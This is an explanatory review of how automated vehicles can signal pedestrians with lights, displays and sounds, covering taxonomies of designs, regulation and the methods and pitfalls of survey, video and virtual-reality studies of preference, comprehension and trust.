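# Visual, auditory and combined signals from automated vehicles to pedestrians: what surveys and video studies show about preference and understanding

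## How a driverless car can signal to pedestrians

Before crossing a street without traffic lights, a pedestrian has to judge whether an approaching car will stop. Human drivers often make this clear with a glance or a raised hand, but a driverless car has no driver to do so. Car makers and researchers have proposed that automated vehicles instead use external lights, displays or sounds to communicate with other road users. Researchers usually call such a signal an external human-machine interface (eHMI). It can be visual, auditory or a combination of both. For about ten years, researchers have tested these options with pedestrians, often through questionnaires and videos, to find out which ones people like, which they understand and which make them willing to cross.

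### Motion cues

Pedestrians in present-day traffic get most of their information from how a car moves, such as whether it is slowing, stopping or edging forward, according to *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of the field. Anyone at the kerb can read these motion cues, along with the car's speed and distance, without any added signal. The review also cites early Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden driver made an ordinary car look driverless, and the familiar cues still largely worked.

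Braking is part of stopping, whereas a lamp only signals a stop, and the signal can be false if the lamp is faulty or badly timed. Pedestrians also have lifelong experience with moving cars but no experience with pulsing lights.

Still, a car's movement can be ambiguous. The car may be slowing for the pedestrian, a parked van or a passenger waiting further along the street. Gentle braking is hard to detect head-on from a distance, and once the car has stopped, pedestrians cannot tell from its movement when it will set off again. Human drivers fill these gaps with eye contact and gestures. An added signal could partly do the same, because it can start before the braking becomes visible and show why the car is braking. The earlier reviews that Tran and colleagues compared mostly agree that motion alone does not resolve every situation, and that a signal should at least replace eye contact by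 letting pedestrians know the vehicle has detected them.

### Lights, displays and sounds

*Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) is the usual classification of the options. It sorts 70 designs, collected from papers, patents and company showcases up to June 2019, along 18 dimensions.

Abstract light is the most common visual form, and the standard example is the light band, a strip of lamps across the bumper, grille or windscreen that signals through its pattern. *Multi-Modal eHMIs* (Dey, Senan and colleagues, 2024) tested a band that glows a steady cyan when the car is going to keep driving and pulses slowly when it is going to yield. A slow pulse doesn't resemble giving way, so pedestrians have to learn what it means. They can understand a text display ("Stopping", "Please cross") without learning a code if they know the language and are close enough to read it.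 Symbols such as a walking figure or an arrow don't depend on language, though people in different countries may interpret them differently. A projector can also show the message on the road, typically as a zebra crossing in front of the car. A smaller group of designs gives the car eyes or a smile.

Auditory signals can be speech or non-speech sounds. A loudspeaker that announces "safe to cross" is explicit, but only to people who understand the language, and traffic noise can garble it. A bell or chime is short and abstract, so pedestrians have to learn what it means, as they do with the light band. Beeps are even simpler, and people already associate them with reversing lorries and crossing signals, which may help or mislead them. A continuous hum can change pitch with the car's speed. In the version Dey and colleagues built for their experiment, the hum stays at a constant pitch while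 the car drives on and drops in pitch as the car brakes, so pedestrians can hear the car slowing down as well as see it.

Light and sound each work in some situations where the other fails. Sound reaches people who are blind, who are looking at a phone, or whose view is blocked by a parked van. A light shows which car is signalling, whereas a bell could come from any car in a line. Glare and bad weather make lights harder to see. Street noise drowns out sounds, and pedestrians would be confused if every car on a street rang. Neither light nor sound is good at addressing one person. In the 2020 collection, 47 of the 70 designs broadcast their message to everyone nearby, including people the car was not giving way to.

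Most proposed designs rely on visual signals. Dey and colleagues found a visual element in 68 of the 70 designs they examined (97%), and 48 designs used only visual elements. Abstract light appeared in 48 designs, symbols in 20, text in 16, projection in 12 and human-like features in 10, with some designs using several of these. Sound appeared in 20 designs, of which 6 used speech, 9 used other sounds and the rest did not specify. Another count of 20 designs (29%) covers those that combined a visual element with at least one other type of signal. This percentage is often given as the share that combined visual and auditory signals, which is nearly right. A few designs added vibration or a movement of the car's body, but the counts imply that at least 18 used both visual and auditory signals. The figures describe designs proposed as of 2019, many of which were never built.

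### Warnings and yielding messages

An automated vehicle can use a yielding message to show that it is stopping, or has stopped, to let a pedestrian cross. It can use a warning to signal danger or to tell the pedestrian not to step out. A pedestrian who misses a yielding message loses a few seconds, but one who misses a warning, or believes a yielding message from a car that then fails to stop, can be injured.

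The best argument for making a warning audible is that it has to reach people who are not paying attention. A yielding message mostly goes to someone who is already standing at the kerb and watching the car, so sound has less of an advantage over light. Results for a bell that means "this car is stopping" are therefore weak evidence about a horn that means "stay back".

Most studies described as warning studies test yielding messages. For example, Dey and colleagues, summarising earlier work, list an experiment with a horn, music and a "verbal warning" whose words were "safe to cross". Of the 70 designs in the 2020 taxonomy, 45 convey that the vehicle is yielding, and only 4 convey just a warning.

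A yielding message can either describe what the car is doing ("Stopping") or instruct the pedestrian ("Please cross"). The reviews that Tran and colleagues compared favour description, although pedestrians in some experiments prefer a direct instruction. An instruction to one person may be wrong for the next, who has a second car coming in the other lane. It also raises the question of who is liable if the pedestrian obeys and is harmed. Even so, 29% of the designs in the 2020 taxonomy gave advice or instructions. A pedestrian can also easily mistake a description for an instruction, taking a pulsing light to mean "the car is asking me to cross" when its designers meant only "the car is yielding".

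### Two theories about combined signals

Using both light and sound seems the obvious choice if sound can make up for the limits of light. One psychological theory supports combining them, and another counts against it.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory suggests a benefit from combining visual and auditory signals. It holds that seeing and hearing draw on partly separate attentional resources, so a person whose eyes are busy can take in information by ear with less interference than if it also came through the eyes. A pedestrian judging a car's speed is using their eyes, but their ears are fairly free. Dey and colleagues used this theory to hypothesise that adding a bell, a hum or both to a light band would help pedestrians understand sooner that the car is yielding.

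By contrast, Richard Mayer's redundancy principle, applied to the street, implies that repeating a message adds mental load without adding information. Mayer, an educational psychologist, studied how people learn from multimedia lessons. Learners tend to learn more from an animation with a spoken explanation than when the same words also appear as text on the screen. The text draws their eyes away from the animation, and they spend effort checking the written words against the spoken ones.

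Neither theory was developed for street crossings. Wickens's is chiefly about people doing two things at once, and a light and a bell with the same meaning are not two tasks. Mayer's lessons last minutes and end in a test of learning, while a crossing decision takes seconds. The theories may also conflict less than they seem to. A car that says "safe to cross" while displaying the same words is very close to Mayer's bad case, because a pedestrian who reads the display stops watching how the car moves, just as a learner who reads on-screen text stops watching the animation. A light band with a bell involves no reading, so Wickens's reasoning is more plausible there. The answer could well depend on which light and which sound a researcher combines. Both theories also concern how quickly and easily people take in a message, so neither predicts whether pedestrians will like the signals.

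### What 620 publications agree and disagree on

Tran and colleagues assembled 620 publications on external signals from 2014 to mid-2025, of which 563 treated them as a main subject. Few papers appeared before 2017, but roughly 90 to 100 came out each year from 2019 to 2024. Pedestrians were by far the most studied road users, with 424 papers. Light-based designs appeared in 163 papers and displays in 153, while sound, either alone or supporting a visual signal, appeared in only 44, so the imbalance in the 2020 taxonomy has persisted.

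According to the review, researchers agree that any signal should be a simple visual cue that is easy to understand, makes the vehicle's intention clear and describes the vehicle rather than instructing the pedestrian. They still dispute whether cars need external signals at all. Sceptics argue that pedestrians already act mainly on the car's movement, so signals are unnecessary, and that every added light competes for limited attention. They also worry that people will come to rely on the signal and stop checking the car, and they see no principled way to choose among the dozens of rival designs. Supporters reply that signals complement movement and can correct a misreading of it, that road users say they want them, and that braking cannot show whether a computer is driving.

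Tran and colleagues would ask when a signal helps, whom it helps and in what form, rather than only whether it helps. They compare the dispute to the one over audible signals at pedestrian crossings in the twentieth century, when even the major American organisations of blind people took opposite sides. That debate later shifted to which crossings needed them. The comparison is fair, but it does not show what form a signal from a car should take, and there is little evidence on that. Most studies test one channel at a time, and the few that compare channels have small samples. Several reviews nonetheless recommend that car makers prioritise combined signals, although the existing comparisons are not enough to justify this. The studies also differ so much in their measures and settings that Tran and colleagues could not pool their results.

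### Signals on the road, and the rules for them

Very few of these signals are in use on public roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has the most developed set. According to Tran and colleagues, it introduced a dome of lights on the roof in 2020, at first to show riders which car was theirs. By 2023 the dome also displayed symbols, including icons about crossing pedestrians and a message to cyclists that a door was about to open. The cars also had audio alerts for emergency crews and a melodic tone to help riders with low vision find their vehicle. Waymo added legally required reversing beeps in 2025. Many of these signals serve passengers, cyclists and emergency crews more than pedestrians waiting to cross. The Chinese operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on motion cues, and there is no public record of either widely deploying an external signal.

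Mercedes-Benz uses turquoise lights to show when its Drive Pilot system is in control. It tested them in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 and now has a German test permit that runs to July 2028. Cesar (2026) explains in *U Europu stižu tirkizna svjetla na autima* that the lamps are in the front and rear light clusters and the mirror indicators, and that Drive Pilot works only in the right-hand lane of German motorways, at up to 95 km/h. Few pedestrians will encounter it there. More importantly, the lights don't show whether the car will yield.

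Designers chose turquoise, or cyan, because other lamps and traffic signals already used the remaining colours. In 2020 Dey and colleagues judged only 25 of their 70 designs to comply with the colour rules then in force. But existing lighting law may not allow a colour that no other lamp uses, and China has acted on this. Its national standard permits only white, yellow, amber and red lights on the outside of a car, as Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) points out. Other road users had also complained that the turquoise lamps were too bright and badly placed. Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) dates the ban on newly certified passenger cars to 27 July 2026. In August it was still undecided what would happen to the hundreds of thousands of cars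 that already have the lights. In October the ministry published a draft revision of the standard for comment, and Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) reports that it rules out the lights on cars with Level 2 assistance, where the driver must keep watching the road. This restriction makes sense, because pedestrians can learn nothing from a lamp that means "nobody needs to watch" on one car and "the driver should be watching" on another.

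In the United States, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, drafted a rule in October 2026 that would let manufacturers fit four to eight cyan lamps, which would switch on only when the automated system is driving and nobody has to monitor it. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, notes that the lamps would be optional, would have to shine steadily and could not be extended with more cyan lighting along the body. A pulsing cyan band, which researchers have favoured to show that a car is yielding, would not meet these requirements. A United Nations working party met in Geneva the same month to discuss a common colour, brightness and position for the lamps. Singapore already requires a distinctive light on automated vehicles, also to show the driving mode.

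Those who write rules for automated vehicles have given sound much less attention than visual signals. The rules and standards listed in Tran and colleagues' review include several on lamps or visual communication but none devoted to sound. The law does require the external sound that pedestrians hear most often, but for a reason unrelated to automation. Electric cars are so quiet at low speed that people, especially blind people, may not notice them. The European Union therefore requires all new electric and hybrid cars to make a continuous artificial sound at speeds up to about 20 km/h. The American rule applies below 30 km/h, and China has had its own rule since 2019. Driverless electric cars must make this sound too. It is an audible motion cue, from which pedestrians can tell that a car is near and roughly what it is doing, but not whether it will give way.

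## How preference, comprehension and trust are measured

A pedestrian may like a signal but misread it, or understand it well but rely on it when the car is not stopping. Studies of external signals therefore have to measure preference, comprehension and trust separately, and some do so only by asking for an opinion on each. In the survey behind *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), respondents compared a fully driverless car that had an external signal with one that had none. About 88% would prefer the car to have the signal and 84% found its intention easier to understand with it, but only 75% trusted it more. Respondents evidently distinguished between the questions. However, all three figures are based on opinions, and the 84% may include people who misunderstood the signal without noticing.

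### Preference

The simplest way to measure preference is to have people rate each signal, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Ratings show how much more people like one signal than another, and whether they like either of them. But some people avoid the ends of the scale while others give top marks freely, and several decent signals can get almost the same average.

Ranking the signals prevents ties, because each participant has to put them in order, but it doesn't show whether a participant strongly or only slightly prefers the first signal to the second. A participant who dislikes all the signals must still put one of them first.

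In a forced choice, participants compare two signals and pick one, which is easier than rating a signal on a scale. A statistical model then uses all the choices to place the signals on one scale. Participants can't answer "neither", and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five signals to 45 for ten.

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles*, used both ratings and forced choices between pairs to compare the same ten signals. Their 20 participants judged how well each signal conveyed a given message, rather than how much they liked it, but the two methods have the same strengths and weaknesses whether they measure comprehension or preference. The signals included light bands, a single lamp, beeps, ordinary flashing headlights and a combination of a fast-pulsing light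 band and a fast beep. For the message "I am giving way", flashing headlights ranked first in the forced choices, significantly ahead of seven of the other nine signals. On a six-point rating scale, the fast-pulsing band averaged 4.58, the combined signal 4.57 and the headlights 4.18. The averages for all ten signals ranged from 2.24 to 4.58, but the differences were not statistically significant, perhaps because a technical fault had left only 11 to 17 ratings per signal. Forced choice thus revealed differences that the ratings did not, though the settings also differed, since participants made their choices in a virtual reality headset and gave their ratings at a computer screen.

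### Comprehension

Many studies measure comprehension by asking people how clear a signal is. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians' Perspective*, did this with 90 participants, 85 of whom gave valid answers. The youngest was 9 and nearly a fifth were over 60. They watched animated clips of a car braking from 30 km/h and stopping at a zebra crossing. A purely visual display on the car's roof used one of six styles: Chinese text, text with a symbol, a symbol alone, a traffic light, arrows, or a tick and cross. Each style had a green version that gave the pedestrian priority and a red version that meant they should wait.

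Participants used a five-point scale to rate whether each display was "visually clear and self-explanatory", whether it made them more confident about crossing and how satisfied they were with it. Text scored highest overall (4.09), followed by text with a symbol (3.86), but the difference was not significant. Both scored significantly higher than the other four styles, which ranged from 2.51 to 3.05. People over 60 rated text higher than most younger groups did.

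Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that text would lead to faster comprehension among older people and people who don't know the traffic rules, but they report no answer times and no count of right and wrong answers. Their study shows that text seems clear to people. It probably is, but their own explanation for the low scores of the arrows, ticks and traffic lights shows why comprehension needs to be tested. A green light on a car could mean that the car may go or that the pedestrian may go, and someone who confidently picks the wrong meaning can still give the display five out of five for clarity.

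The same study also includes weak evidence about sound. In answer to open questions about how cars should communicate, 34 participants named visual signals and 24 named auditory ones, which Guo and colleagues describe as a strong preference for visual signals combined with sound. None of the participants had heard a signal in the study, so their answers concern only the idea of sound. Hearing real signals near their homes might change their minds.

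Researchers can test understanding by asking what a signal means and marking the answer right or wrong. Open questions bring out unforeseen misreadings, but someone has to judge the answers. Multiple choice is easier to mark, but participants can guess, and the options may reveal the meaning. Researchers can also time the answer, since a pedestrian who needs four seconds to work out what a light means has understood it too late to benefit much. Times are only useful alongside accuracy, because misunderstanding a signal is worse than understanding it slowly.

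Even a right-or-wrong score depends on what researchers count as wrong. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, showed still street scenes to 20 students and discarded the data from one. In most scenes, a car 9 or 20 metres away had a red or green sign on its roof, with words or a symbol. The students had to decide as fast as they could whether it was safe to cross, and any decision that disagreed with the sign counted as an error. A quarter of the decisions were errors (466 of 1,867). However, the 20 images with the highest error rates all had a green sign, and in 18 of them the car was close. Many of these students had probably understood the sign but decided not to trust it. They do seem to have misunderstood one symbol, which was meant to show that the car was slowing. It had the highest error rate, and the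 students rated how understandable it was at only 3.6 out of 10.

A test should also check whether people give the same signal two incompatible meanings. In Lee and colleagues' 2019 study, the combined signal scored 4.57 out of 6 for "I am giving way" and 5.38 for "I will start moving". If the study had tested only the yielding message, the signal would have looked successful. A pedestrian who acts on the wrong message could walk in front of a car as it pulls away. Lee and colleagues suggest that people took the rapid flashing and beeping as a general "be aware".

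Scores also depend heavily on whether participants have had the signal explained to them. *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 40 people each made 144 crossings in a walk-in simulator without being told what the signals meant. Half of them saw flashing headlights on some of the braking cars, and the other half saw a slowly pulsing light band. With the headlights, people started to cross about a second earlier than they did without a signal, beginning in the first block of trials. The light band had an effect only after a block with 12 signalled stops, and on average it brought crossings forward by 0.2 seconds. Participants could see the headlights from slightly further away (31 metres against 28), but the researchers think familiarity mattered too.

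Testing people the first time they see a signal is right for judging how well it would work for a visitor who has never encountered a driverless car. Results after the signal has been explained are closer to how well a resident would understand it after some weeks. Comparing two signals at first sight is misleading when only one has to be learned. Fewer people will then understand a light band with a bell than text, even if the two would be equally clear after ten encounters.

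### Trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements about the car or its signal. In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), 37 people in virtual reality encountered a car that announced its stop with a light panel and the spoken word "Stopping". They then rated their agreement with "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system" on a five-point scale. They separately rated predictability, using statements such as "The system state was always clear to me", and perceived safety, by placing themselves between pairs such as anxious and relaxed, or unsafe and safe. They also rated the mental demand of the crossing on a 20-point scale.

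High trust in a signal is desirable only if it is justified, meaning that people rely on the signal when it is correct and hold back when it is wrong. Researchers can't observe whether people hold back if the signal is never wrong. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) defines overtrust as relying too heavily on the car's signals without critically assessing the traffic. In its experiment, the car displayed its level of confidence in its own decision. Trust and perceived safety rose particularly when the displayed confidence was high, which is roughly the pattern expected if trust is well calibrated.

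Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested reliance on a signal directly by making it fail. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each completed 50 crossing trials at the University of Leeds, walking across a street projected around them. A car came round a corner at 30 mph and either stopped for them or drove on. A bright white light band pulsed on most of the cars that stopped, coming on one second before the car began to brake for half the participants and one second after for the other half. The consent form had told everyone that the light meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not stop.

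In the first 36 trials the light was always accurate, and each participant saw it 18 times. In trial 37 the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and arrived just under three seconds later. Twelve more normal trials followed, and the light was wrong again in trial 50.

The researchers excluded seven participants who repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Of the 53 who remained, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed in the first failure. Some stepped back after noticing it wasn't slowing, and others would have been hit. In the 12 earlier trials with an unlit car that drove on, participants had been on the road only four times in total. The exclusions partly explain this low number, but the increase is still large, and the light is the obvious cause.

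After each trial, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10. When the light failed, average trust fell to around 2. It mostly recovered as soon as the light worked again, but it stayed significantly lower over the next 12 trials in the group that had been seeing the light early. Both groups also waited longer before stepping out. When the light failed a second time, 5 of the 53 participants were on the road. A single failure therefore affected how people crossed more than the quick recovery of their ratings would suggest.

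Participants had been told in writing that the light meant the car would yield, and 18 encounters had confirmed it, so their reliance on it was reasonable until the signal failed. It is therefore a little unfair to conclude from this result, as is sometimes done, that pedestrians follow lights blindly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues show that a reliable signal can make people stop checking the car's movement, and that about a third of a young group did so within an hour. The simulator had no sound, so the study could not test whether adding a bell would make this better or worse.

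### The User Experience Questionnaire

Several studies of external signals use the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ), which was designed for software and other interactive products. Schrepp's *User Experience Questionnaire Handbook* (2023) describes 26 pairs of opposite words, each rated on seven points from −3 for the negative word to +3 for the positive one. The pairs belong to six scales, which HRI Scale Database's *User Experience Questionnaire* (2025) also lists in full. Eight of the pairs make up the short form, the UEQ-S.

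| Scale | What it covers | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Overall liking | annoying–enjoyable, bad–good, unlikable–pleasing, unpleasant–pleasant, unattractive–attractive, unfriendly–friendly |
| Perspicuity | Ease of understanding and learning | not understandable–understandable, difficult to learn–easy to learn, *complicated–easy*, *confusing–clear* |
| Efficiency | Getting the task done without wasted effort | slow–fast, *inefficient–efficient*, impractical–practical, cluttered–organized |
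| Dependability | Feeling in control | unpredictable–predictable, *obstructive–supportive*, not secure–secure, does not meet expectations–meets expectations |
| Stimulation | Interest and motivation | inferior–valuable, *boring–exciting*, *not interesting–interesting*, demotivating–motivating |
| Novelty | Originality | dull–creative, *conventional–inventive*, *usual–leading edge*, conservative–innovative |

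The short form gives a practical score, usually called pragmatic quality in papers, from the first four pairs in the table, and an enjoyment score, usually called hedonic quality, from the other four. Schrepp recommends the short form only where the full version would take too long, for example when people judge several variants in one session, as they normally do when comparing signals.

Averages between −0.8 and +0.8 count as neutral, and anything higher is positive. Averages above +2 are very rare because averaging people's differing answers pulls the result towards the middle, so 1.5 is a strong score. The short form also has an overall score, the mean of all eight pairs, which Schrepp advises readers to interpret with care. A signal that scores 2.0 for practicality and 0 for enjoyment gets the same overall score of 1.0 as one that scores 0 for practicality and 2.0 for enjoyment, but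 most pedestrians would be better off with the first.

Some of the questionnaire's word pairs are poorly suited to rating signals on a street. Schrepp gives the example of a social network whose users may have taken "secure" to refer to their personal data, and a pedestrian might take it to mean "safe from being hit". The novelty pairs are a bigger problem. Pedestrians understand flashing headlights at once largely because the signal is conventional and usual, but both words lower its score on this questionnaire. Two of the eight pairs in the short form give higher scores for novelty, so a new combination of light and bell has an advantage unrelated to crossing safely. The perspicuity pairs measure how clear a signal seems, as Guo and colleagues' ratings did.

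### Willingness to cross

Researchers can also ask participants whether they would cross. If the answer is yes or no, the result is the share who would cross, and papers often compare signals by the odds of a yes. This measure is easy to understand and resembles the real decision, but it doesn't show how sure people were or, unless the researchers also time the answer, when they decided. Answers can also change with experience. In *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, 14 participants returned after three weeks, and for every display, a larger share of them were willing to cross than the first time.

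With a continuous slider, participants continually rate how willing they are to cross as the car approaches, from not at all willing to fully willing. The resulting curve shows whether a signal makes people willing sooner, even if everyone is willing once the car has stopped. However, a setting of 60% has no equivalent at the kerb, where a person either steps out or doesn't. Participants also use the slider differently, with some moving it cautiously and others pushing it from one end to the other.

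How safe people feel needs its own measure. In Lee and colleagues' 2022 simulator study, a headlight signal made people start crossing much earlier than a light band did, but participants' ratings of how safe the crossing felt did not differ significantly between the two.

### An invented example

Suppose ten people watch clips of two cars. One displays the word "Stopping" to show that it is yielding, and the other uses a pulsing light band and a bell for the same purpose.

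| | Text alone | Light band and bell |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose this signal | 3 | 7 |
| Correctly said what it meant | 9 | 6 |

A paper could accurately report only the first row and recommend the combined signal, or only the second and recommend text. People may choose the bell because it is pleasant or because they imagine needing it while looking at a phone, even if they did not understand it in the clip.

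The totals also don't show which participants misunderstood a signal. If all four people who misread the combined signal were among the seven who chose it, most of the people who preferred it had misunderstood it.

### Two rules for reading the results

A non-significant difference means that the study could not rule out chance, which happens easily in small groups, so it does not prove that two signals are equal. In the invented example, neither the 7 to 3 preference nor the gap between 9 and 6 correct answers would be significant. At the first failure in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment, 9 of the 25 people who were used to a late light were on the road, compared with 10 of the 28 who were used to an early one. The p-value was 1.000, about as far from significant as possible. Yet a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 26 percentage points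 in either direction, so timing could still matter a good deal. To show that two signals are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, then collect enough data to exclude anything larger. In UEQ charts, two averages can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap.

Scores for preference and comprehension don't measure safety. People most often chose flashing headlights for "I am giving way" in the 2019 forced-choice task, and the same signal prompted the earliest crossings in 2022. *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) tested the headlights and the slow light band on a car that sometimes braked for a queue at a traffic light further on, rather than for the pedestrian. The 29 people whose data were analysed had 14 collisions in virtual reality, 11 of them with the headlights. People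 became more cautious as the trials went on. The numbers are small, and only five participants accounted for all the collisions.

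## How video stands in for the street

Most ratings and crossing decisions come from people looking at a screen or wearing a headset. Of the 20 experiments in Rouchitsas and Alm's review, *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (2019), eight showed the car on a monitor, seven used virtual reality and only five used a physical prototype. Video costs little and nobody can get hurt. Every participant also sees the same car brake at the same moment, which a human driver can't repeat exactly on a real road. But researchers have to choose what participants see and hear, and several of those choices affect visual and auditory signals differently.

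### Making the clips

Researchers who animate a car can control its speed, braking and lamps exactly and stage dangerous encounters, while those who film one can show real braking. Dey and colleagues filmed a car with a hidden driver and added the lights and sounds on a computer. One recording can then be used for every signal, so the clips differ only in the signal. But a lamp added on a computer doesn't dazzle anyone or fade in low sun. Real lamps are awkward to film. Hoggenmueller, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Based Interface Prototyping*, recorded a light strip on a working automated vehicle. They had to film in the early evening to make the strip visible, then clean up the grainy picture.

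The researchers used a 360-degree camera, which records video that surrounds a viewer wearing a headset. The viewer can look in any direction but can't step forward, because the scene was filmed only from where the camera stood. The researchers had a person stand directly behind the camera to discourage participants from moving about.

The camera normally takes the pedestrian's place at the kerb. In *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behavior*, Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020) mounted theirs 1.61 metres above the ground and used a wide-angle lens. Most participants watched on a 24-inch monitor. By a rough calculation, a car filmed at 40 metres looks as small on that monitor, viewed from 60 cm, as a real car about 60 metres away. On a phone held 30 cm away, it looks as small as a real car about 120 metres away. People at home may therefore fail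 to read a text display or notice a pulsing light that would be obvious at the kerb, though the size of the screen does not affect how well they hear a bell.

The signal can start before the car brakes, at the same time or afterwards. In Dey and colleagues' clips, it started when the car was 60 metres away, and braking began at 45 metres. At 50 km/h, the signal was therefore the only indication that the car would stop for about a second. Starting early in this way favours any signal over none. A bell can also be recognised sooner than a pulsing light that starts at the same time. One ring is enough to notice a bell, but viewers can't tell a pulsing lamp from a steady one until its brightness changes, and at 0.75 pulses a second a full cycle takes 1.3 seconds.

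Dey and colleagues explained each signal with a demonstration clip and told participants that they could always trust it. Their results therefore don't show how people respond when they misunderstand a signal or have good reason to doubt it.

Participants usually see every signal, so differences between people don't distort the comparison, but the order can affect the results because people get quicker with practice and may be bored by the end. Eight signals can be arranged in 40,320 orders, too many to test them all, so researchers shuffle the clips for each person or use a small set of orders in which every signal appears equally often in each position, a method called counterbalancing. This evens out practice and boredom, but someone who starts with a combined light and bell has to learn both at once, while someone who has already met them separately knows both when the combination appears.

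A study without a clip of a car that has no signal can rank signals but can't show that any of them helps. Judging by Rouchitsas and Alm's descriptions, only three of the eight monitor experiments had such a baseline. Responses to the baseline can also change during a session. In one of the three, a green lamp on the front of the car lit up whenever the car slowed, and people who had got used to the lamp became slower to notice braking without it. If the baseline clips came last, the lamp would seem more useful than it was.

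Some of the cars in the videos must drive on without yielding, because otherwise participants could get every answer right by always choosing to cross. A car that holds its speed is easy to judge, so some researchers add one that slows down and then continues, which tests whether a signal can correct a misleading motion cue.

### Playing the sound

Sound from a small source in the open loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The distance doubles three times between 5 and 40 metres, so a bell is about 18 decibels fainter at 40 metres than at 5. To most people, the nearer bell would sound three to four times as loud. The loss on a real street may be somewhat smaller, because buildings and hard ground reflect sound.

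If the clip plays the bell at a fixed volume, the bell sounds equally loud whether the vehicle is near or far. For example, if researchers set the playback to match a bell that measures 70 decibels at 5 metres, participants hear 70 decibels even when the vehicle on screen is much farther away.

| Distance to the car | Bell on the street | Bell in the clip | Excess in the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 52 dB | 70 dB | 18 dB |
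| 20 m | 58 dB | 70 dB | 12 dB |
| 10 m | 64 dB | 70 dB | 6 dB |
| 5 m | 70 dB | 70 dB | 0 dB |

With 60 decibels of traffic noise at the kerb, the real bell would be fainter than the noise until the car was about 16 metres away. If the car approached as in Dey and colleagues' clips, the bell would have been ringing for almost four seconds by then. People can hear a bell through somewhat louder noise, so they would probably notice it sooner, but a participant in a quiet room hears it from the first ring. Turning the clip down would not correct the volume at every distance, because a level that is right for 40 metres is 18 decibels too low at 5 metres. At any fixed volume, participants also lose a cue to distance, because the bell does not get louder as the car approaches.

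Researchers can make a video's soundtrack change as the car approaches. Dey and colleagues raised the sound level and added the Doppler effect, the shift in pitch that a moving source produces. But they played the sound through the screen's loudspeakers in a silent laboratory, with no traffic noise to mask the signals.

When people take part at home, researchers don't know how loud the sound is. One participant may have a laptop at full volume and another a phone that is nearly mute. Small loudspeakers also reproduce low notes badly. The hum in Dey and colleagues' experiment has fundamental frequencies of 43, 65 and 87 hertz, and a phone would play little except the overtones, so people at home would be rating a thinner sound. Researchers can ask participants to wear headphones, adjust the volume to a reference sound and type in a word they hear. These checks catch muted devices, but researchers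 still don't know the actual loudness.

Ordinary playback also loses direction, because every sound comes from the screen or the headphones. When a clip has only one car, participants never have to work out which car is ringing, and the difficulty of doing so is one of the main objections to sound on a busy street. In *Virtual Urban Field Studies*, Dongas, Grace and colleagues (2024) tested vehicle sounds with 360-degree film and ambisonic audio, which records and reproduces sound from all directions and can preserve the direction of a bell when the listener's head turns. They note that very few published virtual studies of pedestrians and automated vehicles had focused on sound. None of the eight monitor experiments in Rouchitsas and Alm's review included sound, so the early support for external signals from screen studies applies only to visual ones.

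### Participants who never look away

Sound should help most when a pedestrian isn't looking at the car. But participants who are asked to watch a screen and judge an approaching car will see a light as soon as it comes on, so a bell has little to add. If such a study finds that adding a bell makes no difference, the result applies to attentive people at the kerb. The bell could still be very good at alerting someone who is reading a message.

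People who take part at home sometimes look away, and researchers can't tell when. Rouchitsas and Alm advise caution with online surveys because researchers can't ensure attention as well as they can in a laboratory. These lapses can't replace a test with distracted pedestrians, because a bored participant may have stopped listening as well as looking.

Researchers could instead give participants a second task, such as answering messages on a phone while the car approaches. They could also have participants start with their backs to the road, as Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) did in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*. Those participants turned round on instruction when the car was about 40 metres away. The car had only a light signal. If it had also sounded a bell before they turned, they would have heard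 it before they could see the light.

### The same encounter in four settings

Fuest and colleagues tested whether video produces the same results as a real encounter. Thirty-four people stood beside a test track while a real car approached, its driver hidden under a seat cover. Another 37 met a simulated car in virtual reality. A third group of 46 watched two sets of clips, one of the real car and one recorded from the simulation. The car had no external signal, so participants could rely only on its movement.

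The car approached at 28.5 km/h. It then braked gently from 40 metres and stopped, braked hard from about 15 metres and stopped, kept its speed and passed, or slowed to 13 km/h before speeding up and passing. Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they knew what the car would do, then said what that was and whether they would cross. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong about what the car would do.

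| What the car did | Real car | Virtual reality | Film of real car | Film of virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked early and stopped | 0% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Braked late and stopped | 77% | 30% | 62% | 64% |
| Kept its speed and passed | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Slowed, then passed | 71% | 41% | 32% | 28% |

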